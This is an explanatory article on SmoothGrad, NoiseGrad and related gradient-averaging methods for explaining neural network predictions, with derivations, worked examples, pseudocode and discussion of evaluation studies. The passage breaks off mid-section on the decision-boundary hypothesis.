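# SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad: explaining neural networks by averaging gradients over noise

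## What a gradient map shows and how it is judged

SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad are three methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Each averages many gradient maps computed with random noise. A gradient map shows how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in each part of its input. SmoothGrad applies the noise to the input, NoiseGrad applies it to the network's weights (the numbers learned in training), and FusionGrad applies it to both. Researchers use these methods mostly on image classifiers, but the same calculation can be applied to other numerical inputs, such as temperature maps.

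### From a class score to a map

A classifier takes an input $x$, computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input consists of features, which for a colour photograph are the red, green and blue values of its pixels. Many networks convert the scores into probabilities in a last step, but people who explain predictions usually work with the raw scores. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on gradient maps for large image networks, justifies this choice by noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

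A textbook example shows what the derivative of a score means. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, take a photograph in which one pixel has a red value of 232. Raise that value to 233, leave everything else alone, and suppose that the cat score falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in the score divided by the change in the feature approximates the partial derivative of the score with respect to that feature. Doing this for a whole image would take one run of the network for every feature, plus one for the unchanged photograph. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the weight updates in training, yields all the derivatives from one forward and one backward pass. In the layout of the original image they form the gradient map:

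$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Many papers call a gradient map a saliency map or a sensitivity map. The plain gradient is the map computed once, without noise, and is the baseline for all three noise methods.

Simonyan and colleagues justified the map using a linear model. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight would measure its pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. A large derivative therefore means that a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. The approximation holds only in a tiny region around the image.

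Turning the derivatives into a picture takes a few more decisions. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour, and each has a sign. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, the paper that introduced the method, also found absolute values clearer for ordinary photographs, because the sign depends on the setting. A ball has negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits that are always white on black. Smilkov and colleagues also capped the highest values at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still computes its saliency maps as the absolute gradient of the predicted class's score.

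### Why anyone wants one

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier uses the right features. If most of the cars in a training set are on highways, a classifier can score well by recognising the highway, and then fail on a car in a field. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) argue in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that in medicine or self-driving cars, someone has to make sure that the model relies on the right features. Scientists can also use explanations to find patterns in their data. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method* (XAI means explainable AI), trained networks to recognise the decade from a map of yearly temperatures, and an explanation of such a network may point to the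 regions where warming is visible.

There is decent evidence that gradient maps carry some of this information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in photographs, with a network trained only on the objects' names, not their positions. Their method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was not restricted in this way. Although 46.4% is a high error rate for locating objects, it is far lower than a map of random specks would produce.

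### Two readings of the grain

Much of a gradient map looks like random specks. Smilkov and colleagues show one for a photograph of a gazelle and concede that such maps only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. They leave open two explanations for the specks. The specks may be meaningless, caused by a derivative that fluctuates sharply with small changes to the input. Or the map may be accurate, and the network bases its decision on pixels scattered across the image. Averaging out the fluctuations loses nothing if they are meaningless, but if the map is accurate, averaging hides from the user that the network depends on scattered pixels.

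They leaned toward meaningless fluctuation as the explanation and supported it with a plot. They added a very small amount of random noise to an image, then moved in steps from the original to the noisy version, recording the derivative for a single pixel at each step. A person cannot tell the two versions apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivative varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

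Part of the cause is the ReLU, a very common unit in image networks that outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope of the whole score can jump whenever a small change in the image switches a unit on or off. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed that in plain deep networks of ReLUs, the gradients at different inputs become less correlated as layers are added, until they resemble white noise. They found the effect much weaker in residual networks, where shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers. Their analysis covers networks before training, and they expected training to reduce the effect. Their result therefore makes the fluctuations in a trained classifier plausible but doesn't establish how large they are.

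In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) looked for a case in which the gradient map was plainly wrong. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch was unrelated to the class, yet the gradient maps highlighted it too. The researchers concluded that the maps can be wrong, but warned that irrelevant features may not cause all of the noise in them.

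A network may respond to a patch that is useless for the task, so this experiment is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Kim and colleagues suspect that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features between input and output. If so, a bright corner in the map correctly shows that the network passes on features from that corner. Those features may still have little effect on the decision. In a separate test on 100 images, they found that blanking out the network's internal responses to the background changed the decision less than blanking out its responses to the object.

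Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) give the best support for the view that the grain accurately reflects the network, in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks that differed only in how much the sharp corner in the ReLU was rounded off. On three image datasets, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, networks with a sharper corner had more fine grain in their gradient maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues take the grain as a sign that the network relies on high-frequency information, meaning that it responds abruptly to small differences in pixel values. In their view, a method that smooths the map after training explains a smoother surrogate function instead of the original network.

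Their result links the grain to the function that the network computes. It is weaker evidence that the scattered pixels decide the class, because a function's slope can vary sharply while its value hardly changes. Mucsányi and colleagues make a similar distinction. The grain is not a calculation error, because the gradient gives the true rate of change for an infinitesimal change to one pixel. But they doubt that anyone needs to know why a network preferred its prediction for this image over its prediction for an imperceptibly different one. The question is still unresolved, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies SmoothGrad while describing it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model.

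### Sensitivity and contribution

A perfectly clean gradient map could still be the wrong thing to look at. Take a score that depends on two features:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The derivative of the score $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is $w_1$. This is the score's sensitivity to $x_1$, meaning how much $y$ would change if $x_1$ changed slightly. The contribution of $x_1$ is the amount it adds to the score, $w_1x_1$, which is zero when $x_1$ is zero, however large the weight.

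Sensitivity and contribution can rank features in opposite order. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar in $x_2$ adds \$10 to the prediction, while an extra dollar in $x_1$ adds only \$1.05. But if the person invests \$100,000 in $x_1$ and \$1,000 in $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes \$105,000 of the predicted \$115,000 and $x_2$ only \$10,000. Montavon and colleagues make the same distinction for a network that detects cars. Sensitivities show what would make the image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car.

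In a network the gap can be wider still, because scores level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the case of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its one feature grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire rise. Contribution methods try to recover what the derivative misses, or at least to take the size of the feature into account:

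- Input times gradient multiplies each feature by its derivative, which in the linear score above gives exactly $w_1x_1$.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input (often all zeros) to the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between the two inputs.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, shares out the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and keeps the total constant until it reaches the features.

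Contribution methods have drawbacks too. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value zero, input times gradient can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Multiplying by the image can also make a map look sharp simply because the photograph is sharp. Sarpong and Commey hold that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions along with the map.

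The terminology is confusing because Bommer and colleagues call contribution methods "salience methods", while a "saliency map" is usually the absolute gradient, which is a sensitivity. They class SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad as sensitivity methods if the maps being averaged are gradients, since an average of sensitivities is still a sensitivity.

### Judging a map without a right answer

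There is usually no ground truth to check an explanation against. Bommer and colleagues note that having one would require either perfect knowledge of how the network handles its information or a network engineered for the purpose. Judging a map by eye is a poor substitute. If the gazelle's map is bright on the grass, the map may be bad, or it may correctly show that the network relies on the grass. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations over methods that may reflect the network better. Researchers therefore test for properties that a good explanation should have.

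*Robustness* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that robustness matters to users because people tend to assume that an explanation for one input also holds for others that look the same to them. Robustness alone does not make a method good, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly robust.

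*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. A common test is to alter the features that the map ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Definitions of faithfulness differ between tests, and some are stricter than others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, requires an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region.

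*Complexity* is how widely an explanation spreads importance over the features, and its opposite is sparseness. Low complexity is considered good because a map that singles out a few features is easier to read. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the word differently, to mean fine spatial grain. A map without such grain can still spread importance over the whole image.

A *randomization test* checks whether an explanation depends on the model. The map should change when the tester scrambles the network's weights or asks for a class that the network did not predict. If it stays much the same, it probably reflects the image more than what the network learned. A method that only traced the outlines of objects would fail this test, even if its maps looked convincing.

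These names are not standard. Subhash and colleagues observe that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. A method can also do well on one property and poorly on another. In the climate study, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad matched the contribution methods on robustness and scored better on randomization, but worse on faithfulness and complexity. The plain gradient showed the same pattern without any averaging, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from adding noise and how much from using gradients.

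## How to compute SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad computes the gradient map many times, on slightly different versions of the input, and averages the results. The network stays as it is. To explain a score for class $c$:

1. Choose an input noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Make a noisy copy of the input by adding to every feature its own random value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
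3. Compute the gradient map of the score $S_c$ at the noisy copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $n$ maps, then average them feature by feature.

As a formula, with $\varepsilon_i$ standing for the $i$-th set of random values:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In pseudocode, with the noise level given as a share of the input's range:

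```
SmoothGrad(x, c, share, n):
    sigma = share * (max(x) - min(x))
    total = array of zeros, same shape as x
    repeat n times:
        noise = normal(mean 0, std sigma, same shape as x)
        total = total + gradient of S_c at (x + noise)
    return total / n
```

Every gradient has to be computed for the same class, even if the network would label some of the noisy copies differently. Noise can also push a pixel below black or above white. The code listing in Snyk's *How to use the saliency.base.SaliencyMask function in saliency* adds the noise without clipping such values. With clipping, the derivation below would no longer hold exactly. SmoothGrad takes $n$ forward and backward passes instead of one.

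### What the average estimates

Imagine that $n$ is so large that chance no longer matters. The average is then the expected gradient under the noise, and this turns out to be the exact gradient of another function. Define the blurred score as the average score over all noisy copies of $x$:

$$\tilde{S}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \int S_c(x+t)\,\varphi_\sigma(t)\,dt$$

Here $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise, a bell curve of width $\sigma$. Now change one feature of $x$ by a tiny amount. Every noisy copy shifts by the same amount, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes in the individual scores. Dividing by the size of the shift gives

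$$\nabla \tilde{S}_c(x) = \int \nabla S_c(x+t)\,\varphi_\sigma(t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}\left[M_c(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

A SmoothGrad map therefore estimates the plain gradient of the surrogate $\tilde{S}_c$. Tests of faithfulness assess how well the surrogate represents the original model.

The derivation requires the score to be continuous. ReLU networks meet this requirement because only their slope jumps, not their value. The derivation fails for a staircase function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the steps. The average slope is therefore also zero, even though the blurred staircase rises.

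Smilkov and colleagues had already described their average as an approximation to smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) formalized this idea in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*. Smoothing a rough function with a narrow bump is called mollification, and averaging over random copies is Monte Carlo integration, a way to estimate an integral that is too large to compute directly. They prove that the estimate is unbiased and converges to the smoothed gradient as $n$ grows. Their definition of a mollifier requires the bump to be exactly zero outside some region, which rules out a Gaussian, but the derivation above does not need that condition.

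The argument for SmoothGrad applies to other noise distributions as well as the bell curve. Zhou and colleagues tried four others on pre-trained ImageNet classifiers, including a rectangular one, which draws all values in an interval with equal probability. Adding noise changed the maps' scores more than the choice of distribution did. For locating the labelled object, the plain gradient scored 0.641 and the five smoothed versions scored between 0.675 and 0.704, with the bell curve highest. For sparseness, the plain gradient scored 0.559 and the smoothed versions between 0.508 and 0.520.

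### What blurring does to a ripple

The effect on fine grain is easiest to see on a single ripple, $a\sin(kx)$, where $a$ is its height and $k$ its frequency (in radians per unit of $x$). Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a\sin(k(x+\varepsilon))\right] = a\sin(kx)\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(k\varepsilon)] + a\cos(kx)\,\mathbb{E}[\sin(k\varepsilon)]$$

The last term vanishes because positive and negative noise values are equally likely and their sines cancel. For normally distributed noise, $\mathbb{E}[\cos(k\varepsilon)] = e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so averaging multiplies the ripple's height by this factor and leaves its frequency and position unchanged.

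Take a score with a steady trend and a tiny fast ripple:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(300x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 3\cos(300x)$$

The plain slope is 4 at $x = 0$ and $-2$ at $x \approx 0.0105$, although the trend has a slope of 1. A plain gradient map would show a strong positive influence at one point and a negative one right beside it, even though the ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01.

With noise of $\sigma = 0.01$, $k\sigma = 3$, so the shrinking factor is $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$. The smoothed slope is $1 + 3 \times 0.011 \approx 1.03$ at $x = 0$ and 0.97 at the neighbouring point. The trend is unchanged, because averaging a straight line over symmetric noise gives the same line. The maximum rate of change of the slope falls from 900 to about 10, which is why a smoothed map changes much less when the input moves a little.

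At the same noise level, slower ripples keep much more of their slope, with 14% left at $k = 200$ and 61% at $k = 100$. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the combination of gradient and noise as a band-pass filter. Taking the gradient multiplies a ripple by its frequency $k$, which exaggerates fine detail, and the noise then suppresses the finest. The product, $k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$. SmoothGrad therefore emphasises detail of a certain scale, set by $\sigma$. Changing $\sigma$ alone can swap two pixels in the ranking if the score responds to one in fast ripples and to the other in slow ones.

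"Frequency" here means how the score varies as a pixel's value changes, not the spatial frequency of the image. SmoothGrad does not blur the image or average neighbouring pixels of the map.

### The same map from a linear fit

You can get the SmoothGrad map without computing gradients by using a simplified version of LIME, a popular explanation method. LIME perturbs an input, records the model's output for each perturbed version, and fits a simple model to the results. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplified version, called C-LIME, which is for continuous features. C-LIME draws the perturbations from a normal distribution around the input and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It omits LIME's distance weights, its penalty on complicated explanations and its step of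 sorting feature values into bins.

They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected result if they use the same noise. For noise of equal size on every feature, both give feature $i$ the value

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\left(a_i,\, f(a)\right)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is the noisy input and cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. For C-LIME this is the textbook formula for a regression slope. For SmoothGrad it follows from Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions according to which the covariance between the noise and $f$ equals $\sigma^2$ times the expected gradient. In the ripple example, a straight line fitted to enough noisy points around $x = 0$ would also have a slope of 1.03.

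A SmoothGrad value can be read as the slope of the straight line that best fits the score across all the noisy copies of the input, whereas the plain gradient is the slope at a single point.

The experiments of Agarwal and colleagues agree with the theorem, but they are small. The researchers trained networks with two layers of ten units on three tabular datasets, the widest with 15 features. The two explanations converged at around 100 perturbations. Photographs would need far more, because a least-squares fit needs more samples than it has weights, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 features. SmoothGrad gets a derivative for every feature from each backward pass, so it remains the practical choice wherever gradients are available.

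Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, takes the theorem to suggest that perturbation and gradient methods do not differ meaningfully on average. That goes too far, because the proof covers only the simplified variant of LIME, and LIME as normally used weights its samples and restricts the number of features.

Agarwal and colleagues also derive a limit on how fast a smoothed map can change. If the gradient never exceeds $G$ in size, their limit is $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of movement in the input. This limit is too small for $f(x) = |x|$, where $G = 1$ and the smoothed slope changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ around zero. Their proof drops a factor of two, and restoring it gives a valid limit of $G/\sigma$. More noise still makes the map steadier, and the limit does not depend on the number of features. In the ripple example the limit is 400, far above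 the actual rate of 10, because it applies to every function with slopes of up to 4.

### The evidence from 2017

Smilkov and colleagues had no such theory and relied on visual evidence. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and a small convolutional network for MNIST's handwritten digits. They inspected the maps for a random sample of 200 images by eye and reported no quantitative test because they had no ground truth.

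The researchers looked for two qualities in the maps. The first was visual coherence, meaning that the bright areas lie on the object and not on the background. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those images. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested that noise may affect the network's response differently depending on the texture.

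The SmoothGrad paper also checked whether a map distinguishes between two objects in the same picture, such as a cat and a dog. It scaled the maps for both classes to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other, and coloured the result red and blue. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects better than the other methods did, though this was again judged by eye.

The SmoothGrad paper also tested networks trained on noisy images, a common way to make a network less dependent on the details of its training data. This made even the plain gradient maps cleaner. Using both noisy training and SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than using either alone or neither. However, training with noise produces a different network, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

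The early work showed that SmoothGrad maps look better, which is weak evidence of any other advantage. Researchers measured the method's performance later, and one of the first large tests found that one detail of how the gradients are averaged mattered more than averaging them at all.

### Signed, absolute or squared

The formula above averages signed derivatives, so positive and negative values cancel. A user who wants only the strength of the influence can take absolute values after averaging, or can remove the signs from each map before averaging. The order makes a large difference, as the ripple example shows:

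| Calculation for $f$ at $x = 0$, with $\sigma = 0.01$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain slope, no noise | 4 |
| Average of the signed slopes (SmoothGrad) | 1.03 |
| Average of the absolute slopes | 2.03 |
| Average of the squared slopes (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 5.57 |
| Variance of the slopes (VarGrad) | 4.50 |

SmoothGrad-Squared does not appear in the 2017 paper. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an unpublished variant but the default in the released code. It is still the default in the *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a Google research group, where the smoothing function squares every map before averaging. To get the method of the 2017 paper, users have to turn off the function's "magnitude" setting.

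The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. In the example that is $1.07 + 4.50 = 5.57$, so four fifths of the squared result comes from the ripple that SmoothGrad is supposed to remove. More noise doesn't help, because the average of the squares settles at 5.5, while the trend alone would give 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues extend their band-pass description to squared maps with a formula in which noise again damps the fast ripples, but the formula fails in this simple case. The squared variant mostly shows where the gradient is large or unstable, and is not the gradient of a blurred score.

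There is still a good argument for squaring the gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that, because the noise is symmetric, SmoothGrad misses any part of the score that is symmetric around the input. Suppose a pixel already has the ideal brightness for its class, so that the score falls if it gets darker or brighter, as in $f(x) = -x^2$ at $x = 0$. The slopes on the two sides cancel and SmoothGrad returns zero, although the pixel clearly matters, whereas averaging the squared slopes gives $4\sigma^2$.

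Hooker and colleagues tested the variants by blanking out each method's highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, then training new networks on the altered training images. A good ranking should make the new networks much less accurate. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient map and sometimes did worse, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both. Squaring a single map without adding noise helped only slightly.

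This result is hard to reconcile with the original argument for SmoothGrad. If the fluctuations were meaningless, a method that keeps their size should do worse than one that cancels them. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the opposite happened, though they noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects. The gradient may fluctuate more strongly on the object than on the background. The size of each fluctuation could then show where the network is responding to something, even if its sign is useless.

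### From numbers to a picture

The choice between signed and absolute values also arises when displaying the map. PAIR has one function that combines the absolute values of the colour channels into a greyscale image, and another that keeps the sign and puts zero in the middle of the scale. A squared map has no negative values, so a signed display makes no sense for it.

Both functions cap the values at a chosen percentile, such as the 99th. Capping matters more when the derivatives are squared, since a pixel with ten times the typical derivative then has a hundred times the typical value. Capping is only for display. A cap at the 99th percentile gives the top 1% of pixels the same brightness, which erases their order, so any test that removes pixels by rank should use the uncapped map.

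Multiplying the map by the input is a bigger change, because the map then estimates how much each input value contributes to the output instead of how sensitive the output is to that value. Smilkov and colleagues showed their results both with and without it. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured its effect on Integrated Gradients by deleting pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of rank, where a lower score is better. Multiplication made the maps look better but raised the score from 0.182 to 0.204.

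### Smoothing other methods

SmoothGrad can average the maps of any method that gives every feature a value, not only plain gradients, with that method taking the place of $M_c$ in the formula. Galinkin therefore calls SmoothGrad an extension of existing methods rather than a method in its own right. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation and judged, again by eye, that it made the maps of both more coherent.

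The meaning of the average then depends on the method inside the loop. Guided Backpropagation does not compute the gradient of the score, so averaging its maps does not give the gradient of the blurred score. The values of Integrated Gradients add up to the score of the input minus the score of the baseline. After averaging with a fixed baseline, they still add up to a difference in scores, but with the blurred score in place of the input's score. For input times gradient, multiplying by the noisy input inside the loop gives a slightly different result from multiplying by the clean input afterwards. The difference is $\sigma^2$ times the curvature of the blurred score.

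Applying SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients also multiplies the number of gradient computations. Hooker and colleagues used 25 Integrated Gradients steps for each of 15 noisy copies, or 375 gradients per image.

Software libraries make SmoothGrad easy to apply, but their default settings differ. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, has a wrapper called NoiseTunnel that returns the average, the average of the squares or the variance for any method it is given. By default it returns the ordinary average of 5 copies, with a noise level of 1.0 in the input's own units, which is as large as the whole range for pixel values between 0 and 1. PAIR defaults to 25 copies with noise of 15% of the range, and squares the values before averaging. Its own example of smoothing Integrated Gradients leaves the squaring on, so the returned values lose their signs and no longer add up to a difference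 in scores.

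## How to compute NoiseGrad

NoiseGrad leaves the input alone and perturbs the network. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, multiply every weight by its own random factor close to 1, compute the gradient map of the altered network, and average the maps of many such networks. To explain the score for class $c$:

1. Save a copy of the network's weights, and choose a weight noise level $\sigma$ and a number of networks $M$.
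2. For every weight, draw a random factor from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Set the weight to its saved value times this factor.
3. Compute the gradient map of $S_c$ at the unchanged input $x$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $M$ maps, average them feature by feature, and put the saved weights back.

Writing $S_c(x; W)$ for the score that the network computes with weights $W$, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the formula is

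$$\hat{M}^{\mathrm{NG}}_c(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_x S_c(x;\, W \odot \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2 I)$$

In pseudocode:

```
NoiseGrad(x, c, network, sigma, M):
    saved = copy of all weights and biases of network
    total = array of zeros, same shape as x
    repeat M times:
        for each array W in saved:
            factor = normal(mean 1, std sigma, same shape as W)
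            set the matching array in network to W * factor
        total = total + gradient of S_c at x
    set all weights and biases of network back to saved
    return total / M
```

Each round's factors must multiply the saved weights, not the previous round's noisy weights, or the noise accumulates. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the combined factor on each weight would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 after 25 rounds, and little of the trained network would remain. Forgetting to restore the saved weights at the end is worse, because the program then keeps making predictions with noisy weights. The network should also run in evaluation mode, since dropout and batch normalization otherwise cause additional changes during each pass.

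### The gradient of an average network

A SmoothGrad map estimates the gradient of a blurred score. NoiseGrad has a surrogate too, namely the average score of all the perturbed networks:

$$\bar{S}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[S_c(x;\, W \odot \eta)\right], \qquad \nabla \bar{S}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\nabla_x S_c(x;\, W \odot \eta)\right]$$

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so averaging the sampled networks' gradients gives the gradient of their average output. ReLU networks have corners where the derivative does not exist, but Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) prove in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that the two are still equal for almost every input. Their theorem covers plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Averaging the maps saves a lot of memory, because explaining the average output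 directly would mean holding all the sampled networks at once. The equality does not hold if the user removes the signs from each map before averaging.

Mehrpanah and colleagues accordingly class noise on the weights with noise on the input, as another way of building a smoother surrogate.

### One unit, step by step

A single ReLU unit is enough to compare the two kinds of noise. Let its output be $\mathrm{relu}(wx - b)$ with $w = b = 1$. The slope with respect to $x$ is $w$ when $wx > b$ and zero otherwise, so the output has a corner at $x = 1$. At $x = 1.05$, the slope without noise is 1.

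If the input noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a noisy copy stays on the active side of the corner when its noise is greater than $-0.05$, a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. This happens with probability $\Phi(0.25) = 0.599$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The slope is 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.60.

Now put noise of 0.2 on both parameters instead. The weight becomes $\eta_1$ and the bias $\eta_2$, and the unit is active when $u = 1.05\,\eta_1 - \eta_2$ is positive. This quantity has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of

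$$s = 0.2\sqrt{1.05^2 + 1} = 0.29$$

The unit is therefore active with probability $\Phi(0.05/0.29) = 0.568$. Its slope when active is $\eta_1$, which tends to be above 1 in those cases, because a large weight helps to switch the unit on. The standard formula for two jointly normal variables takes care of this, with $\varphi$ as the normal density:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\eta_1 \mathbf{1}_{u>0}\right] = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{0.05}{0.29}\right) + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\eta_1, u)}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{0.05}{0.29}\right) = 0.568 + \frac{0.042}{0.29}\times 0.393 = 0.625$$

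The same calculation at other inputs gives:

| Input $x$ | Plain slope | Input noise 0.2 | Weight noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.401 | 0.482 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

Both methods turn the jump at the corner into a gentle slope, and far from the corner both leave the gradient nearly unchanged.

The results are similar because adding $\varepsilon$ to the input of this unit has exactly the same effect as subtracting $w\varepsilon$ from its bias. If only the bias were noisy, NoiseGrad would also give 0.599. The extra 0.026 comes from the noise on $w$.

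The two methods are no longer equivalent when the bias is zero. The corner of $\mathrm{relu}(wx)$ lies at $x = 0$ for any positive weight, so multiplying the parameters cannot move it. At $x = 0.05$ SmoothGrad still gives 0.60, but NoiseGrad gives 1, the same as the plain slope. In a unit with several inputs, the noise would tilt the boundary, but the boundary would still pass through the origin.

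Without corners, NoiseGrad changes nothing on average. In the linear model $S = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$, each perturbed network has the derivative $w_j\eta_j$ for feature $j$, and the expected value of $\eta_j$ is 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\right] = w_j\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j] = w_j$$

Stacking linear layers makes no difference, because the factors in different layers are independent and the mean of their product is again 1. The same is true of a ReLU network as long as the noise doesn't switch any units on or off. Any systematic difference between a NoiseGrad map and the plain gradient of a ReLU network must therefore come from units that switch.

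A finite sample adds error, however. For a linear model, every SmoothGrad sample equals the exact gradient, but the NoiseGrad average over 25 networks with $\sigma = 0.2$ has a typical error of 4% of each weight. Depth increases the error because the factors multiply. Along a single path through 18 layers, the product of the factors has a standard deviation of about 1, five times that of one factor. A real network has many paths and their errors partly cancel, but the same weight noise level can still be mild in one network and destructive in another.

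### The decision-boundary hypothesis

Bykov and colleagues arrived at NoiseGrad through a puzzle about SmoothGrad, which works best with input noise of about 10% to 20% of the input's range. In their experiments, noise that large pushed inputs across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, and accuracy fell significantly. They took this as a sign that SmoothGrad does more than average out small fluctuations. They hypothesized that it also collects gradients from near the boundary, where they expect the function to be steepest. If so, moving the boundary towards the input should work as well as moving the input towards the boundary.

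The NoiseGrad paper illustrates the method with a small network trained on points in a plane. The points form four clusters, two for each class, and the network separates the classes perfectly. Each draw of weight noise gives a slightly different boundary between the classes, and the averaged gradients vary more smoothly across the plane than the plain ones. The researchers also noticed that where the plain gradient is constant over a whole area, SmoothGrad leaves it constant, while NoiseGrad's gradients differ slightly from point to point. Some of that variation may be sampling error, since weight noise doesn't change the expected gradient unless it switches units on or off.

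Stronger evidence comes from pictures of handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, where the right answer is roughly known because only the digit can reveal the class. Bykov and colleagues increased the weight noise in several architectures and measured how well the maps picked out the digit. The maps generally improved until the networks had lost about 5% of their accuracy, and then got worse, so they used that 5% loss as their rule for setting the noise. The hypothesis also predicts that the maps should be best at the point where the networks' predictions begin to fail.

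A simpler explanation for the peak is that more noise averages out more of the grain, until the perturbed networks no longer recognise digits and their gradients become useless. This also predicts a rise followed by a fall, without giving the decision boundary any special role. At a 5% loss of accuracy, a perturbed network on average misclassifies only about one in 20 of the images that the original got right. If the signal came from networks whose decision boundary has crossed the input, a small minority of the networks would therefore have to dominate the average.

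Whether a minority can dominate depends on which output the user explains. In a classifier with two classes that converts a score $s$ into a probability $p$, the gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla s$$

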